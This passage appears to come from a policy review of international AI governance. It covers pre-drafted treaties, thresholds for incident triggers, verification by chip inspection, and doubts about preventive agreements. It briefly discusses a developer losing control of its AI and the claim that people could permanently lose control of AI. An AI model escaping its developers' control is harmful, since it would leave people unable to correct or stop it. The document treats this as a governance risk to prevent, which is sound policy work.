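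The main danger of preparing a text in advance is that leaders can more easily adopt a bad rule quickly. After an incident, they want to be seen to act, and the prepared draft may have been written for a different problem. Leicht warns that the leaders who wrote the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War sidelined their experts and satisfied public anger at Germany, with disastrous results. The comparison is loose, because the victors imposed that treaty on a defeated country, but bad rules can do harm in technology policy too. Chesterman mentions that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a 2001 moratorium.

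Bad treaty rules are also hard to undo. Governments had updated only 38 per cent of the environmental agreements that Laurens and colleagues studied, and any one of the three original parties can block a change to the 1963 test ban. Drafters could make an AI agreement expire after a few years unless its members renew it. That would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would also let opponents end a good agreement by doing nothing.

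These risks are a reason to keep the drafts short and revise them often, because a text based on models from two years earlier may already be out of date. They are not a strong reason to stop drafting. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments usually produce some kind of rules after a crisis anyway, and critics are more likely to find a draft's faults if they have a year to read it.

Triggers need equally careful wording. Gomez and colleagues designed an eight-step test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied it to ten cases. The test classed five as needing international coordination and two as needing an alert, and discarded three. It worked well for sudden, severe events with an identifiable AI cause, but less well for harms that accumulate.

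They also found that existing laws mostly apply only after somebody has been hurt. One threshold in California's law is met only if an incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. Theft of a model's trained parameters counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By contrast, countries must report even one case of smallpox to the WHO. Gomez and colleagues would treat a developer's loss of control over its AI the same way. The July attack would probably have met that test on the first day, but nobody has reported deaths or damage that would put it near California's higher threshold.

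If the threshold is low, a trigger based on a continuous harm is always active, and officials will learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise instead, as banks do with fraud. But even a well-chosen trigger depends on information that companies hold and may not want to share, and it cannot force a government to act on the warning. The ten cases also cannot show how often the test would raise a false alarm, because the researchers chose them as incidents worth examining.

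### Preparing to verify an agreement

Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they needed an agreement very soon. International inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Governments could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Most of the less intrusive methods would take years of research, so Scher and Thiergart want that research to start before anyone needs it.

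They also favour keeping AI chips in fewer places, partly because fewer governments would then have to cooperate. This fits Barrett's model well. Concentrating the chips would also leave other countries dependent on the few that have them, which Pakistan objected to at the Security Council.

The weak point in their conclusion is the assumption that leaders strongly want an agreement. The verification methods that are ready now require the most access, and governments are least willing to grant it at facilities they consider vital to their security. Leicht notes that researchers have made progress in making verification technically possible, but not in making it acceptable to suspicious rivals. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on even a few inspections a year. But better instruments had by then reduced the number the Americans asked for, and research on AI verification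 could help similarly. That research is useful even if no agreement is close, though some of it may be obsolete by the time one is.

### Leicht's doubt about preventive agreements

Leicht thinks governments will almost never agree on meaningful international rules before advanced AI has caused a serious problem. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has little to gain from a treaty. Countries that joined a Chinese proposal would risk losing access to American chips and models. Other governments know less about AI than the two leading powers and have little to bargain with. He also doubts that most governments understand what is at stake. When the United States announced a plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, he saw little sign that India or the EU bargained hard over their places.

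Even if everyone's interests matched one day, he expects they would diverge before diplomats could finish a treaty. He therefore wants advocates to prepare for narrow agreements that could follow an incident. His examples are the naval treaty of 1922, which the powers signed when Britain could no longer afford an arms race, and the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. He recommends briefing countries that often host or mediate talks, such as Switzerland and Qatar, and writing short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt at short notice. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest similar practical steps, although they are more hopeful that a crisis could lead to lasting institutions.

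The events of autumn 2026 mostly fit his account. Washington and Beijing reached a narrow agreement at the highest level after an incident. His examples also show how fragile such deals are, since he concedes the Iran deal did not last.

Governments set a target date for an ozone protocol before anyone had reported the ozone hole, and they agreed to cut CFCs before scientists had explained what caused it. Preventive agreement is therefore possible, at least when the industry concerned has little to lose, but AI companies have far more at stake than the CFC manufacturer DuPont did.

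A more serious problem is that Leicht's approach depends on governments getting a second chance. They can recover from a cyberattack or a market failure and write better rules afterwards. If Rendall and colleagues are right that people could permanently lose control of AI, a treaty negotiated after that would be useless. To prevent it, governments would have to act on a smaller warning, such as the July attack, while their companies can still stop.
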